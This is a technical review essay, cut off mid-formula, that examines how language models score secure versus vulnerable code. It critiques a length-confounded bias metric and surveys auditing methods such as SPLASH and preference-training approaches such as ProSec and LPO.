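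Melo, Reis and colleagues ran this test on real security fixes in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (2026). Their main finding is that language models show a bias toward insecure code in about 92% of cases. The figure follows from their definition of bias, but that definition is broad, and most of the effect seems to come from fixes making code longer.

### Three measures and a headline

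Melo and colleagues began with 11,205 records of commits (saved changes to a project's code) that fixed known vulnerabilities. They kept only fixes made in one commit to one file and dropped types of weakness with fewer than 30 examples. This left 2,516 secure-vulnerable pairs in 25 CWE categories. The dataset, *DeltaSecommits* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026), is public and includes the code before and after each fix, the CWE number and a severity score. The researchers scored each version as a fragment containing the changed lines and some surrounding code, without a prompt or the rest of the file.

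The six models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, were base models, meaning models straight from pretraining. Melo and colleagues computed three measures for each version. What they call preference is the log-probability of the whole fragment. Fluency is its perplexity, where lower is better. Confidence is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, where lower is again better:

$$H(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[-\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

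The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, whichever token comes next. Low entropy on a patch therefore isn't evidence that the model gave the patch high probability. Suppose the model gives 99% to an insecure function name and 1% to the safe one in the patch. The entropy at that position is 0.06, although the patch's token has a log-probability of −4.6.

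The table gives the share of pairs in which each measure favoured the patched version.

| Model | Log-probability | Perplexity | Entropy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 16.0% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 16.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 9.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 15.5% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 8.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 16.1% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 8.5% |
| Mellum 4B | 15.3% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 7.5% |
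| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 15.0% | 75.9% | 75.6% | 8.2% |

The 92% comes from the last column, where Melo and colleagues call a pair misaligned if any one of the three measures favours the vulnerable version. Even if the measures were three independent coin tosses, 87.5% of pairs would count as misaligned. Perplexity and entropy tend to agree (correlation about 0.68), so the right baseline is probably somewhat lower, but still far above 50%.

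The individual measures give conflicting results. The patch had higher log-probability in only 15–16% of pairs, but lower perplexity in 73–76%. In about 60% of pairs, perplexity and entropy favoured the patch while log-probability favoured the vulnerable version. All three favoured the vulnerable version in about 14%. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability drives the 92% figure. But they also interpret a large effect size for perplexity as a sign that models favour insecure code, even though perplexity favoured the patch in about three quarters of pairs.

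### Why the patches must be longer

Log-probability and perplexity always agree on versions of equal length, so a disagreement means that the lengths differ, and its direction shows which version is longer. Write $N_s$ and $N_v$ for the numbers of tokens in the secure and the vulnerable version, and $p_s$ and $p_v$ for their perplexities. Suppose the vulnerable version has the higher log-probability but the secure version has the lower perplexity. Since log-probability equals $-N \ln(\text{ppl})$, the higher log-probability of the vulnerable version means that

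$$N_s \ln p_s > N_v \ln p_v$$

The secure version's lower perplexity means that $\ln p_v > \ln p_s$, so

$$N_s \ln p_s > N_v \ln p_v > N_v \ln p_s$$

A perplexity is never below 1, so $\ln p_s$ can't be negative. It can't be zero either, because the inequality above would then become $0 > 0$. Dividing both sides by $\ln p_s$ gives $N_s > N_v$.

The patch is therefore longer in every pair where perplexity favours it and log-probability does not, including all of the 60% that Melo and colleagues identify. The table alone gives almost the same figure. For CodeLlama 7B, perplexity favoured the patch in 75.4% of pairs and log-probability in 16.0%, so the patch must be longer in at least 59%.

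Patches were longer on average than the vulnerable code, by 71 tokens with StarCoder2's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and by 136 with Mellum's, with the other models in between. This is unsurprising, since many fixes add a check. In the model-written pairs in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), secure code is also longer, averaging 20.4 lines compared with 17.8 for insecure code.

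An invented example shows how a longer patch produces the pattern in the table. The vulnerable version has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1. The patch adds a 20-token check with an average of −0.5 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged.

| | Tokens | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 100 | −100 | 2.72 |
| Patched | 120 | −110 | 2.50 |

The patch has the lower log-probability because it has more tokens, and the lower perplexity because the added tokens are easier to predict than the rest. Both results would be the same if the 20 added tokens wrote a message to a log file, so neither shows whether the model assigns higher or lower probability to code because it is secure. The study doesn't compare the patch with ordinary edits of a similar size, which would be needed to separate the effect of security from that of length.

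*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) calls a direct comparison of probabilities across different lengths not meaningful. That seems too strong, because the summed log-probability does measure how probable an exact piece of text is, although it doesn't measure security.

### What the length control can show

Melo and colleagues kept the raw sum because, they argue, a length-corrected version would mostly repeat perplexity and would hide the penalty on longer patches. They also argue that length doesn't explain their result. For CodeLlama 7B, the correlation between a pair's difference in token count and whether the model ranked the patch higher was −0.078, and a logistic regression on the length difference found no significant effect (p = 0.595).

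But this correlation can be close to zero even when length decides every single outcome. Take 100 invented pairs:

| Number of pairs | Extra tokens in the patch | Higher log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −5 | patched |
| 82 | +10 | vulnerable |
| 2 | +3,000 | vulnerable |

Here the patch scores higher exactly when it is shorter, and patches are 67 tokens longer on average. Yet the correlation between the length difference and the outcome is only −0.075, because two enormous patches account for nearly all the variation in length, and how much longer a patch is hardly affects the outcome. The real data may well contain such outliers, since none of the filtering steps limits the size of a fix.

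The reported correlation and p-value are also hard to reconcile. With about 2,500 pairs, a correlation of −0.078 is almost four standard errors from zero, which would normally give a p-value near 0.0001 instead of 0.595. The two numbers may come from different subsets of the data, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In their threats-to-validity section, Melo and colleagues concede that the preference measure is sensitive to patch length and may reflect size rather than security. This caveat seems right, and it outweighs the control. A better test would use only pairs of nearly equal length, or measure how the log-probability gap changes with the number of added tokens.

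### A pair of equal length

One pair in the study meets that condition. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The code checked the number of array dimensions only after it had handled subarrays, and the fix moves the check in front. These are the scores from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B:

| | Vulnerable | Patched |
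|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −300.22 | −305.13 |
| Perplexity | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Average entropy | 1.36 | 1.30 |

By the identity, both versions are 187 tokens long, since $300.22 / \ln 4.98$ and $305.13 / \ln 5.11$ both equal 187. The vulnerable version has a log-probability 4.91 higher, which makes it about 136 times as probable. Since the lengths are equal, length can't explain the difference. Perhaps programmers usually write these two steps in the vulnerable order, or perhaps this code was in the model's training data.

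So a model can favour vulnerable code for reasons other than length. Melo and colleagues say that such cases occur in over 90% of their pairs, but this is true only under their any-of-three definition. In the NumPy pair, both log-probability and perplexity favour the vulnerable version. Perplexity did so in only 24–27% of all pairs, so at most about a quarter can be like the NumPy pair. The vulnerable version's lead in that pair is small for a text of this length, at 0.026 per token.

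### SQL injection and a loss without a reference model

Melo and colleagues compare types of weakness by turning the gap in log-probability into a Bradley-Terry loss. This loss is the preference term of CPO, with beta set to 1 and the secure version as the chosen response. They label it "Mean DPO Loss" on the colour scale of their heatmap, but it has no reference model, so it doesn't measure DPO's implicit reward.

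The averages in the heatmap run from 30 to 88. Once the vulnerable version leads by more than a few units, this loss is almost equal to the lead, as in the NumPy pair, where it is 4.92. An average loss of 70 therefore means an average lead of roughly 70, counting pairs where the patched version is ahead as zero. At a log-probability of −1 per token, 70 extra tokens in the patched version would produce a lead of that size. The table shows six of the heatmap's 12 categories for three of the models.

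| Weakness | CodeLlama 13B | Mellum 4B | StarCoder2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 70.8 | 88.4 | 75.3 |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 68.1 | 72.8 | 66.6 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 67.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 45.2 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 37.4 | 48.6 | 38.2 |
| CWE-476, null pointer dereference | 30.3 | 38.8 | 32.1 |

Melo and colleagues write that the losses are highest for memory-safety flaws such as out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) and out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), and lower for injection flaws such as SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Their heatmap supports this only for CWE-787. SQL injection has the second- or third-highest loss of the 12 categories for all six models, while out-of-bounds reads rank seventh or eighth. SQL injection is also on their list of the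 five categories with the worst results for CodeLlama 13B.

Length is a likely reason for the high loss on SQL injection. In that list, SQL injection had the largest drop in perplexity from the vulnerable to the patched version, 2.0 on average, yet the patch had the higher log-probability in only 14% of pairs. An unsafe query often pastes the user's input straight into the command, while a safe one puts a placeholder there and passes the input separately, which tends to take more code.

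Models look safer on SQL when they are asked to write it. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave nine open-weight models common programming tasks and searched the resulting code for known safe and unsafe patterns. Where the check applied, 88% of the models' samples kept the input separate from the SQL command and none pasted it in, compared with 50% and 12% of human answers on Stack Overflow. These models are newer than those Melo and colleagues used, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, Rashidi's results are a reason not to assume that a model with a high loss on SQL pairs will write unsafe SQL.

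### From total probability to generated code

Melo and colleagues defend the summed score by saying that the version with the higher total is the one the model will write under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position and never compares totals. What matters is the first token at which the two versions differ. Suppose the patch continues with "if" at that point and the vulnerable version continues with "copy":

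| | Differing token | Rest of the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Vulnerable | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The vulnerable version has the higher total log-probability. Greedy decoding still starts with "if", and it writes the rest of the patch if each remaining token is the most probable at its position.

If the model samples from its own probabilities, the totals determine how often each exact text appears. But as with long chat answers, any one exact version is too improbable to matter, so how often users get secure code depends on the combined probability of all the secure versions compared with that of all the insecure ones. There are many ways to write a bounds check, so secure code could be likely overall even if each exact version is less likely than the one without a check. In the example, code that begins with "if" has a probability of 0.6, although the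 exact patch has a probability of only 0.3.

### Evidence from ordinary bugs

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) asked a similar question about ordinary bugs, using 8,296 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects. Its language model was much simpler than a neural network and predicted tokens from short sequences that occurred elsewhere in the same project. The study measured the average negative log-probability per token in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity.

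Buggy lines had a higher average than other lines, and the average fell when programmers fixed them. For commits that deleted up to five lines, it fell by 1.19 to 1.26 bits, which lowers perplexity by a factor of about 2.3. When commits that deleted up to 30 lines were included, it fell by only 0.53 to 0.58 bits, perhaps because large fixes also change correct lines.

Melo and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect lower perplexity for secure code, and they found it in most pairs. The fix can still be less probable as a whole, as in one example from Ray and colleagues. A line in Lucene, a search library, created a directory without checking whether this had worked, and it averaged 9.21 bits per token. The fix, which throws an error on failure, averaged 5.34. On a rough count, the original has 6 tokens and the fix has 18, so the totals are about 55 and 96 bits. The fix is more predictable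 per token but far less probable in total, as in most of the security pairs. Fixes were usually longer in Ray and colleagues' dataset too, with 204,242 fixed lines to 88,058 buggy ones.

Predictable code can also be wrong. In another of their examples, a programmer copied a line about one size limit and forgot to change the variable's name. The faulty line had a low average because it was almost identical to an existing line, and correcting it raised the average by 5.75 bits. Insecure code that many programmers write out of habit could be just as predictable to a model.

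In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues measured how much such familiarity matters for neural models. They used 16,899 single-statement Java bugs with their fixes and scored only the changed statement, given the code before it. They also estimated whether each version occurs in Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train these models. The table shows how often the fix had lower perplexity than the bug.

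| Version in the training data | Share of pairs | StarCoder2 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 54% |
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 49% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 44% |

(They tested Mellum 4B as well. For that model they report different preferences by perplexity and by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. One is the reciprocal of the other, so some of these figures must be wrong.)

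Having only the buggy version in the training data was enough to turn a slight preference for the fix into a slight preference for the bug. Melo and colleagues didn't check which versions of their security pairs were in the models' training data. The fixes date from 2022 or earlier, so either version could have been included, and some of the preferences they measured may come from memorization.

The models favoured bugs more strongly in the completions they wrote. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sampled five completions for each pair, which matched the bug exactly far more often than the fix, whichever version was in the training data. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) had already found that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and similar models reproduced known bugs up to twice as often as the known correct code.

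Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute the difference between scores and output to sampling, which can produce the bug even when the model gives the fix better scores. A simpler reason may be that their scores are averages or extremes over a statement's tokens, while how often a model reproduces a statement exactly depends on the probability of the whole statement. They don't report the summed log-probability, which would be the natural score to compare with exact matches.

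### Newer and instruction-tuned models

No one seems to have directly replicated the log-probability comparison on instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests. The nearest result for generated programs is in *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model's average uncertainty per token, the logarithm of perplexity, is a weak sign of insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure program had higher average uncertainty than a randomly chosen secure one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

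In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied eight models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, six of them instruction-tuned, using 1,618 pairs of C code from DeltaSecommits. They examined the models' hidden vectors, not their probabilities. They computed a direction from the difference between the average vectors of the vulnerable and secure versions in a training set. On unseen pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction 83–88% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that scored each fragment without its partner did much worse, ranking a vulnerable fragment above a secure one only about 65% of the time.

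So the hidden vectors contain information that separates the two versions when both are available, though it may not be about security. Melo, Catarino and colleagues note that the direction may partly reflect how commits change code in general, and that there is little suitable data for testing this, such as pairs of C code from before and after a harmless cleanup. Length may also matter, since they report detailed results of their length control only for the classifier for single fragments.

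They also report that vulnerable code in DeltaSecommits is 20% longer on average, whereas the earlier paper reports that patches are consistently longer. For the full dataset, the identity between log-probability and perplexity implies that at least 57% of patches are longer than the vulnerable code, based on Mellum, the model that gives the lowest bound. Vulnerable code could still be longer on average in the C pairs if a few fixes delete a lot of code, or if the two studies included different amounts of surrounding code.

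## Getting a security signal by changing the prompt

The probability a model gives a piece of code depends on the prompt. A flawed line can be the most probable one when the prompt asks for a program, but the same model may give that line a low probability when asked to review the program for security. Rahman and colleagues based their method, SPLASH, on this difference. They tested it on 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks, each with tests that run the code and check its security.

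### Flaws that models write confidently

None of the task prompts named a type of weakness or a security requirement. For each of the 11 open-weight models, between 24% and 60% of the working programs failed a security test. On 80 of the tasks, the failure rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much lower, at 6% and 8%. Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the problem. *SecReason* (2026) found that 13–36% of the working programs from several reasoning models were insecure on CWEval, a benchmark that also supplied some of the SPLASH tasks.

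A model's average uncertainty per token, computed from its own token probabilities, only weakly indicates whether its code is insecure. It ranks an insecure program above a secure one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, of 0.61). On CWEval the AUROC was 0.47, so the models were slightly more confident there when they wrote insecure code.

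Drawing more samples rarely exposes a flaw either. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other program the same model wrote for the same task at the same sampling temperature was also insecure. With three samples per temperature, each program had at most two others to compare against, so a larger sample would probably lower this figure.

Rahman and colleagues also prove that a stretch of generated code can't supply more information about the finished program's security than the total entropy of the model's predictions over that stretch, so code the model predicts confidently can reveal little. Suppose a statement has ten tokens, and the model gives 99.9% to one token and 0.1% to another at each position. The total entropy is about 0.11 bits, while answering an evenly balanced yes-or-no question takes 1 bit. If a model nearly always hashes passwords without a salt (a random value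 that makes equal passwords hash differently), seeing it do so again adds almost nothing to what the preceding text already implied.

The bound applies to different continuations of the same text by the same model. It doesn't rule out a link between confidence and security across tasks, although the AUROC of 0.61 suggests any such link is weak. It also doesn't apply to the probabilities a model gives to finished code under a different prompt.

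Token probabilities are even worse as an absolute estimate of security. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, turned GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities into a confidence score for each program. The average score was about 0.94, but only about 14% of the programs both worked and were secure. When they asked the model in a separate request how likely its code was to be secure, the average fell to about 0.6. That is still far too high, partly because the question told the model to assume that the code worked.

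### Scoring one program under two prompts

SPLASH first removes the comments from a finished program, because a comment about preventing an attack could influence the score. It then gives the task and the program to a second model, the auditor, with one of two prompts. The security prompt asks the auditor to review the code as an attacker would and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The style prompt asks for the same kind of review, but for readability and style.

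The auditor doesn't actually write a review. SPLASH treats the original program as the auditor's reply and computes the log-probability of each token. Most tokens get a high probability under both prompts, since the auditor can copy them from the program it has just read. The score of token $c_t$ is

$$d_t = \log \pi(c_t \mid \text{style prompt}, c_{<t}) - \log \pi(c_t \mid \text{security prompt}, c_{<t})$$

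A token's score is positive if the auditor is less likely to copy the token in a security review than in a style review. A token that is hard to copy in any review, such as part of an awkward name, scores near zero. SPLASH needs no training because it compares the probabilities that one model gives to a program after two prompts, whereas DPO's implicit reward compares the probabilities that two models give to one response.

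In one example, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote a program that evaluates an expression typed by the user. The program passes the expression to Python's "eval" function, which can run arbitrary code, so an attacker could submit commands instead of arithmetic. The SPLASH score was highest on the line with "eval", while the generating model's uncertainty was highest on an earlier line with a list of forbidden terms. Under the style prompt, the auditor gave a probability of 51% to the token that follows "eval" in the program. Under the security prompt, it gave that token less than 1% and gave 74% to a continuation that parses the input safely. This token's score is therefore at least $\ln(0.51/0.01) = 3.9$.

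Many flaws consist of a missing check, so there is no faulty token to find. Suppose a program builds a file path from a user's input and opens the file on the next line, which begins with "return". A safe version would first check the path, on a line that begins with "if". The style prompt might give "return" a probability of 0.95, while the security prompt gives it 0.20 and "if" 0.75 (these numbers are invented). "Return" then scores $\ln(0.95/0.20) = 1.56$, although the word itself is fine. The high score appears on the line after the missing check because the security prompt makes "if" more likely than "return" at that point.

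SPLASH sets negative scores to zero and adds up the rest for each statement. The statement with the highest total is the most likely place for a fix. Adding up the scores for a whole program this way would bring back the length problem, because random errors no longer cancel once the negative ones are gone. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, they add about 0.04 per token, so a secure program of 300 tokens would score about 12 and one of 400 about 16. Secure programs tend to be longer because they contain more checks. Rahman and colleagues therefore score each program by its highest-scoring statement and choose the candidate with the lowest score.

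### Choosing a program and locating the flaw

The main test used up to six programs per task from each open-weight model. It included only pools of programs that had passed their functional tests, with at least one secure and one insecure program in each pool. The fixed auditor was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The static analysers in the table search code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

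| Way of choosing | Secure program chosen |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.0% |
| Fewest static-analyser warnings | 55.7% |
| Lowest uncertainty of the generating model | 64.7% |
| SPLASH, with the generating model as auditor | 67.5% |
| Fixed auditor's yes-or-no answer | 74.2% |
| SPLASH, with the fixed auditor | 74.3% |

In a second tally, over 1,305 pools, SPLASH scored 74%, uncertainty 60% and random choice 53%, so the lead over uncertainty is roughly 10 to 15 points. On tasks that Rahman and colleagues had set aside while designing the method, the gain over random choice was nearly as large. But only about 13% of the 9,889 combinations of 11 models and 899 tasks produced a pool where the choice could affect security.

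Most of the gain seems to come from asking about security at all, because a much simpler yes-or-no question works equally well. Rahman and colleagues asked the same auditor whether the program contained a vulnerability and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The auditor's ability also matters. When Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B audited its own programs, it chose a secure one 50% of the time, compared with 84% for the larger auditor.

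The two-prompt score also helps locate the vulnerability within a program. In 4,091 insecure programs, it ranked the vulnerable statement first 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a random order and 5% for the generating model's uncertainty. Static analysers labelled the vulnerable statements in these programs, and they are better at finding dangerous code than missing checks. In a test on 808 pairs of reference programs, the label was the line that the secure version changes, and SPLASH ranked that line first in 77% of pairs.

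Rahman and colleagues also compared SPLASH with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they asked to name the vulnerable lines in each program. On 120 pools, SPLASH chose a secure program 77% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 68%, but the confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding the flaw. It put the right statement first in 70% of insecure programs, compared with 54% for SPLASH. GPT-5.6 Sol gave no graded score, which probably put it at a disadvantage in choosing between programs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a frontier model is worse at judging security.

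SPLASH scores are comparable only within a task, much as implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The task explains 57% of the variation in whether a working program is insecure, while the model that wrote it explains 6%. Some security tests check a requirement that isn't in the prompt, such as a limit on input size, which an auditor can't infer from the code. For flaws in verifying digital signatures, the AUROC across tasks was only 0.18, so insecure programs usually scored lower than secure ones. Candidates for the same task share its requirements, so these differences between tasks don't affect the choice between candidates. But a developer can't use a fixed score as the threshold for safe code. When Rahman and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 12% of secure programs, SPLASH caught only 32% of the insecure ones.

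### Asking a model for a verdict

One can also show a model two programs and ask which is safer. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) included 207 pairs of programs, one secure and one vulnerable, in CodePrefBench, a benchmark of choices between programs. They took Python code that static analysers had flagged as flawed, used GPT-4o to fix it, and ran the analysers again to confirm the fix.

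Mistral Large 2 chose the secure version in 99.5% of pairs and Llama 3.1 405B in 99.0%, so large models in 2024 could recognise many flaws, at least those that match an analyser's rules. Human developers scored 59.7% by a majority vote of three. But they rated 73.9% of the pairs as ties, which counted as half right, and when they chose a version, they were right about 87% of the time.

The prompt worked better when it named the criterion to judge by. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models to answer "A" or "B" and took the token with the higher probability as the model's choice. When they removed the criterion from the prompt, accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for another.

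Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš found in *Themis* (2026) that the best existing reward model was right about 78% of the time on a later, harder benchmark that adds security fixes from real projects. Reward models that they trained on code preferences reached up to 95%. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that when language models compared two programs directly, much of their error came from sensitivity to which program came first.

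Judging one program at a time avoids the order problem, but a model may flag almost everything. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs, all with formally proven vulnerabilities, and flagged 79% of them. The study presents this as evidence that models can detect flaws they fail to avoid, but the review included no secure programs, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

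*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested for this with real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. Each model judged the two versions separately and had to flag the vulnerable one and clear the fixed one. The table shows four of the seven large or widely used models tested on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Both verdicts right | Both versions flagged | Both versions cleared | Both verdicts wrong |
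|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave both versions the same verdict, but when its verdicts differed, it was right 90% of the time, so its answers do contain information about the fix. Even a correct verdict may have a poor justification. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found fabricated or unverifiable claims in the explanations for about 60% of correct verdicts on vulnerabilities.

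Cichoń and Dmitruk also compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as Rahman and colleagues did, using six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In their tests, the method did no better than chance at ranking the vulnerable version above the fixed one. The larger auditor may explain part of the difference. The SPLASH candidates were also separately written programs, mostly in Python, which can differ in their whole approach, whereas a fix may change one line of a long C function. Some C functions are also vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which a model can't determine from the function alone, whatever the prompt.

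The models' hidden vectors contained more information than their answers. A simple classifier trained on these vectors correctly ranked a median of 78% of the pairs of nearly equal length across 67 models. It was right only 55% of the time when the fix removed code instead of adding it, so it may have learned to recognise added checks rather than vulnerabilities. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between hidden vectors and answers in Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Most of these models did little better than guessing even when the prompt described the weakness and gave four labelled examples.

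## Training on pairs of secure and vulnerable code

Asking a model to review code for security changes its probabilities for that request only. Developers would rather have a model that writes secure code even when the prompt doesn't mention security, and preference training on pairs of secure and vulnerable code is one way to get it. Models trained this way trigger fewer security warnings, often far fewer, but it is less clear that they write more programs that are both secure and working.

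### Where the pairs come from

Real patches are the obvious source of these pairs, but few are usable. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) note in *PROSEC* that an earlier method, SafeCoder, found only 465 suitable examples in 145 million commits. They may be scarce partly because programmers fix most insecure code before they commit it. SafeCoder, the usual baseline in this field, uses one loss term to raise the probability of secure code and another to lower that of vulnerable code, without comparing the two probabilities.

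A language model can also write both versions. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* used GPT-4o to build its dataset, DiSCo. Each prompt combined one of 534 known security issues with one of 75 Python libraries. GPT-4o had to write a vulnerable program, a secure version with as few changes as possible, an explanation of each, and a task description that fits both. This produced 9,987 pairs in 431 CWE categories for about $100.

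The labels were initially based only on GPT-4o's judgement. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, then found problems in 37.4% of the versions labelled secure. The researchers sent the warnings back to GPT-4o for one round of repairs, which reduced the share to 12.7%. A model trained on the unrepaired pairs wrote flagged code in 30.7% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 11.4% after training on the repaired pairs. Two more rounds reduced the share of flagged versions to 9.4%, but GPT-4o started adding needless layers of protection, and models trained on the result wrote slightly worse code.

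The two versions can also differ in more than security. In the study's printed example, the vulnerable program turns off certificate checking and selects an outdated encryption protocol. The secure one corrects this, but it also adds a time limit and error handling. The vulnerable program also passes an argument that the library doesn't accept, so it would crash before opening a connection. A model could learn to prefer the secure version of this pair for reasons unrelated to security.

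### ProSec: flaws in the model's own code

ProSec, the method of Xu and colleagues, takes both versions from the model it will train. Only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard dataset led the model to write code that a static analyser flagged, so another language model rewrites ordinary tasks to make a given flaw more likely. For example, a task to write a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a string becomes a task to write a web application that does this and displays the user's input next to the result. A program that inserts the input into the page without cleaning it has a cross-site scripting flaw (CWE-79), which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. The rewritten tasks triggered about 25 times as many flaws as the originals.

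The target model answers each rewritten task several times. When the analyser flags an answer, the model receives the warning and tries to repair its own code. If the analyser finds nothing in the repaired version, that version becomes the chosen response and the flagged answer becomes the rejected response. Both responses therefore come from the model's own distribution, which helps with DPO's coverage problem.

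An unflagged first answer would be easier to collect, but it may be safe only because it avoids the task. A model asked to list the files in a folder named by the user might instead list a fixed example folder, which no attacker can misuse. Xu and colleagues' example of a proper repair passes the command to Python's `os.system` as a list. That function accepts only a single string, so the repaired program would stop with an error, which an analyser that looks for dangerous patterns wouldn't detect.

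A model trained only on security pairs starts to add protections even where they aren't needed, for example by sanitizing text for a web page in a program that only prints to the command line. ProSec therefore adds pairs for the original tasks, with the ordinary answer as the chosen response and the security-repaired code as the rejected one.

Log-probabilities also help select these extra pairs. Xu and colleagues first train a trial model on the security pairs alone and save ten checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compute the average log-probability per token of an ordinary answer and of the corresponding repaired code. They then keep the ordinary answers whose log-probability falls most consistently as that of the repaired code rises, since security training is most likely to damage these answers.

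They trained on the mixed pairs with SimPO. The table shows the share of programs the analyser flagged on CyberSecEval, a security benchmark covering several programming languages, and the share of working programs on MXEval, a separate set of ordinary tasks.

| | Phi-3 mini, flagged | Phi-3 mini, working | CodeLlama 7B, flagged | CodeLlama 7B, working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50.6% | 40.5% | 52.0% | 34.5% |
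| SimPO on SafeCoder's pairs | 44.7% | 41.8% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| SimPO on ProSec's pairs | 33.5% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 39.9% |

Three other models had 7 to 12 points less flagged code after the same training. ProSec's dataset is about seven times larger than SafeCoder's, but size explains only part of its lead. In a smaller test with Phi-3 mini, a sample of ProSec's pairs the same size as SafeCoder's dataset reduced flagged code from 40.8% to 28.9%, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's. Training with ProSec left 25.0% of code flagged, about the same as the 26.3% left when the untrained model could repair each program up to five times with the analyser's help. Allowing ten attempts lowered this to 19.4%, but a programmer would have to wait for the repairs.

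A low share of flagged programs can come with a loss of working code. In one of the study's control experiments, keeping only a tenth of the ordinary-task pairs reduced the share of flagged programs to 5.9%, by far the lowest in the study, but the share of working programs fell from 42.8% to 15.3%.

ProSec's pairs also worked with other losses. IPO reduced the share of flagged code from 40.8% to 25.9%, close to SimPO's 25.4%, while DPO and ORPO reduced it to about 34%. Xu and colleagues suspect that SimPO's averaging over tokens helps, but IPO's standard loss has no such averaging. They also tuned only SimPO extensively and gave DPO about half as many training steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

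### Localized Preference Optimization

In DiSCo's pairs, on average, only 26% of the tokens in the secure version and 16% of those in the vulnerable version have no counterpart in the other. In the following pair, the first line is open to SQL injection and the second fixes the vulnerability.

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
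```

Suppose each line belongs to a function of 100 tokens that is otherwise the same. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the function | Tokens | Log-probability, secure | Log-probability, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the difference | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| The part that differs | 6 | −6 | −3 |
| Everything after it | 74 | −30 | −27 |
| Whole function | 100 | −46 | −40 |

The opening has the same log-probability in both versions because the text is identical up to that point. The last 74 tokens are also the same, but they follow different code, so their log-probabilities differ slightly. These differences add up to half of the gap between the two totals.

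A loss on the whole function can't distinguish between the two halves. If training makes each of the last 74 tokens 4% less probable after the vulnerable line, the gap shifts by 3 in favour of the secure version. Making the secure query 20 times more probable would have the same effect on the loss, but only this change makes the model more likely to write that query.

Localized Preference Optimization (LPO) removes the shared tokens from the comparison. A program compares the two versions and gives each token a mask value $m_t$, which is 1 if the token appears only in that version and 0 otherwise. The margin is

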